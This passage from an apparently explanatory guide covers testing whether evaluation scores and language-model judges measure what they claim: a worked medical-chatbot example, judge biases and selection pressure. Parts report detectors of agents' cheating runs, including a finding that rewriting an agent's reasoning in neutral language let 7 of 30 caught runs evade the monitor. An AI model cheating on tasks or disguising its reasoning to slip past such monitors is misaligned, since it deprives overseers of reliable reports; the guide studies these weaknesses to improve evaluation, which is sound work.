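The detector evidently relied more on the agent's narration than on its actions. But the fall to 0.62 may understate how much the actions reveal, because part of the drop may come from testing the encoder on runs without reasoning, which were absent from its training. The encoder trained without reasoning gives a fairer estimate, and its result shows that the actions contain evidence of cheating, though much less than the narration does.

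The dataset may contain another surface cue. Before this study, a language model rewrote the reasoning in the cheating runs to remove references to the instructions that prompted the cheating. The other runs apparently did not go through this step, so the encoder may partly have learned to recognise the rewriter's style. Rewriting the reasoning in all the runs with the same model would test this.

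Removing a suspected cue can also rule it out as the explanation for a high score. When Belenky and colleagues removed or scrambled the markers that label commands and messages, the AUC never fell by more than about 0.005.

Testers check only the cues they suspect. It can also be hard to tell a cue from evidence. An agent's reasoning may be the best evidence of what it intended, so it makes sense for a monitor to read it if the agent has no incentive to disguise it.

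### 7. Optimise the score on purpose

The six tests so far use outputs that nobody selected for a high score. To test the effect of selection, the developer generates several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and asks people to label a sample without telling them which answers were selected. Repeating this with 4, 16 and 64 answers per prompt shows whether quality rises, levels off or falls as the score increases.

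With a held-out metric, one not used in the selection, evaluators can check many more outputs than with human labels alone. The metric should differ in method and training data from the score being tested, because related metrics tend to rise together even when quality doesn't improve. For the same reason, it cannot replace the human labels.

Sampling finds only outputs that the model was already fairly likely to produce. A short training run or an attacker can find less likely ones. Belenky and colleagues took 30 cheating runs that their detector had caught and had a language model rewrite the reasoning in neutral technical language, leaving every command unchanged. Seven of the 30 then escaped detection. They also searched directly for short token sequences with extreme scores. In one sequence, swapping a single token raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.003 to 0.877. An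 ordinary test set would not have revealed this weakness.

If the search finds nothing, the score may be sound, or the search may have been too weak.

### 8. Check real outcomes

The final comparison is between the score and what happens when someone relies on the output. For a driving planner, this means letting it drive in a closed-loop simulator and eventually on a road. For a summary of medical notes, it could mean checking whether doctors who read only the summary make the same decisions as doctors who read the notes. Validity researchers call this predictive or ecological validity, and benchmarks seldom test it. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10 per cent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting.

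Checking outcomes can reveal errors in the definition, the labels and the reference, which the other tests rely on being correct. But outcomes are slow to collect, and serious harm is rare. If n independent conversations pass without a harmful outcome, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval for the harm rate is about 3/n. So after 3,000 harmless conversations, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 harmful conversations a day for a service that handles a million a day.

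If a developer uses the score to filter which answers users see, nobody learns what the blocked answers would have done. The developer can at least estimate how many were harmless by having experts review a random sample of them.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a developer wants to grade a medical chatbot by the cosine similarity between its answers and approved ones. For each of 50 approved answers, the developer writes a faithful paraphrase and a near-copy that contradicts the original. The paraphrases average 0.86 similarity to the approved answers, and the contradictions average 0.91. The paraphrase scores higher in 15 of the 50 pairs.

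The averages alone say little, because they could result from a few extreme cases. The pair count is more useful. With p = 15/50 = 0.30, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

which runs from 0.19 to 0.44. The whole interval lies below 0.5, so the developer can conclude that for pairs of this kind the score usually ranks the contradiction above the correct paraphrase. More pairs would narrow the interval. In Kadadekar's study, one encoder placed the safe response closer to the safe average in 40.9 per cent of 1,743 pairs, with an interval of 38.6 to 43.2.

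The interval covers only the random variation from drawing these 50 pairs. If the developer made every contradiction by deleting "not", the result may not hold for contradictions that give a wrong dose. The score might still catch answers on the wrong subject. Reversing it wouldn't solve the problem, because gibberish would then get the highest scores.

Next, the developer has the chatbot write 64 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The average similarity rises from 0.85 for a random answer to 0.95 for the selected one, while the share that doctors approve falls from 70 to 55 per cent. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers the doctors read. If they read 200 random answers and 200 selected answers to a different set of questions, the 95 per cent interval for the fall is about 6 to 24 percentage points. With 50 of each, the interval would run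 from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 34, so the developer could not be sure that the approval rate had fallen.

With the larger sample, the developer can conclude that choosing among 64 answers by this score gives worse results on these questions than picking one at random. This rules out using the score to select answers and is a strong warning against using it as a reward. The fall may occur because some of the 64 answers contradict the approved advice in nearly the same words, as the pairs suggest. The developer can check this by counting contradictions among the selected answers. If there are few, something else must be raising the score, such as stock phrases copied from the approved answers.

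Neither result shows whether the score could still be used to monitor unselected answers for gross errors. Testing this requires measuring the score's AUC on ordinary answers that doctors have labelled.

### Replacing the score with a language-model judge

Many practitioners would drop the similarity score at this point. *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) advises studying an application's actual errors and writing a pass-or-fail check for each kind, using code where possible and a language-model judge elsewhere. For example, a program can check that an estate agent's assistant never suggests an unavailable viewing. The page still recommends similarity for search and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is.

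A judge model can in principle detect a missing "not", but irrelevant features can also sway it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of answers with invented labels attached. They favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950. They also favoured answers attributed to experts most, followed by those attributed to other humans, language models and unknown sources, in that order. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the method to labels for the writer's age, ethnicity and education.

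The direction of a bias can differ between judges. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers expanded with extra text, three models preferred the longer version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one and GPT-4o was almost neutral. A length correction that improves one judge could therefore make another worse.

Newer judges have lost some of these biases but not others. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their measure subtracts chance variation:

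excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by sending the same prompt again

Swapping the order of the two answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 percentage points for the older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. Emotional tone changed the newer judges' verdicts about as much as it had changed the older judges'. All five newer judges also marked down the better answer when it was padded. On questions with a definite answer, they chose the better answer 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but this fell to 77 to 84 per cent after one of the answers was padded or rewritten in an emotional tone. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since the rewriting could have made good answers less clear.

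Lukassen and colleagues also show why a test should put each cue on the better answer as well as the worse one. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. The models avoided the answer with a fake citation, whether it was the better or the worse one. The typical model's accuracy was 66 per cent without the fake citation, 81 per cent with it on the worse answer and 41 per cent with it on the better answer. A test that put the citation only on the worse answer would have made this avoidance look like good judgement.

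A second judge is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Cues changed the verdicts of decision models on almost the same prompts that misled the 2026 language-model judges, with a correlation of 0.95. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Benchmarks were more likely to produce similar rankings if they both used language-model judges than if they tested the same subject. Subject and scoring method overlap in that sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but agreement between two judge-scored tests is not independent confirmation.

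Judges have become cheap, with the five newer models costing 0.31 to 7.28 dollars per 1,000 verdicts. On open-ended questions, 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts changed on a repeat run. A developer who replaces a similarity score with a judge should put the judge through the same eight tests, including the injected cues in the sixth.

### Passing at one level of pressure

A score that passes all eight tests has passed them at the optimisation pressure the developer applied. Quality can rise with moderate selection and fall with more, as in the formula d(α − βd) from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. For the best of n answers, d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented constants α = 2.8 and β = 1, the gain is:

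| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.19 |

Quality improves when selecting from 4 or 16 answers, but with 10,000, the selected answers are worse than random ones. A developer who ran only the two small tests might expect quality to keep improving. The developer could fit the formula's two constants to those tests and extrapolate, but the tests cannot confirm that the formula still holds with 10,000 answers. Training may also find outputs that no feasible amount of sampling would.

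A team can select for a high score without training on it. If it tries 40 prompts, keeps the best-scoring one, and does the same with model versions every month, it is selecting for the score. Bean and colleagues describe how methods gradually become fitted to popular benchmarks even though every developer acts in good faith. They recommend keeping some test items hidden. For a similarity score, the equivalent is a set of references and human labels that nobody consults during development.

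The pressure from attackers is harder to bound, because the developer doesn't control it. Ulurmak and Kurban call for safety results to be reported at numbers of attempts fixed in advance, since a model that withstands ten attempts to break it may not withstand a thousand. The same practice suits similarity scores. If a developer reports that "human approval did not fall when we chose the best of 64 answers", others can check the claim, and the next developer can see the need to test again before choosing from 1,000 or using the score as a reward.
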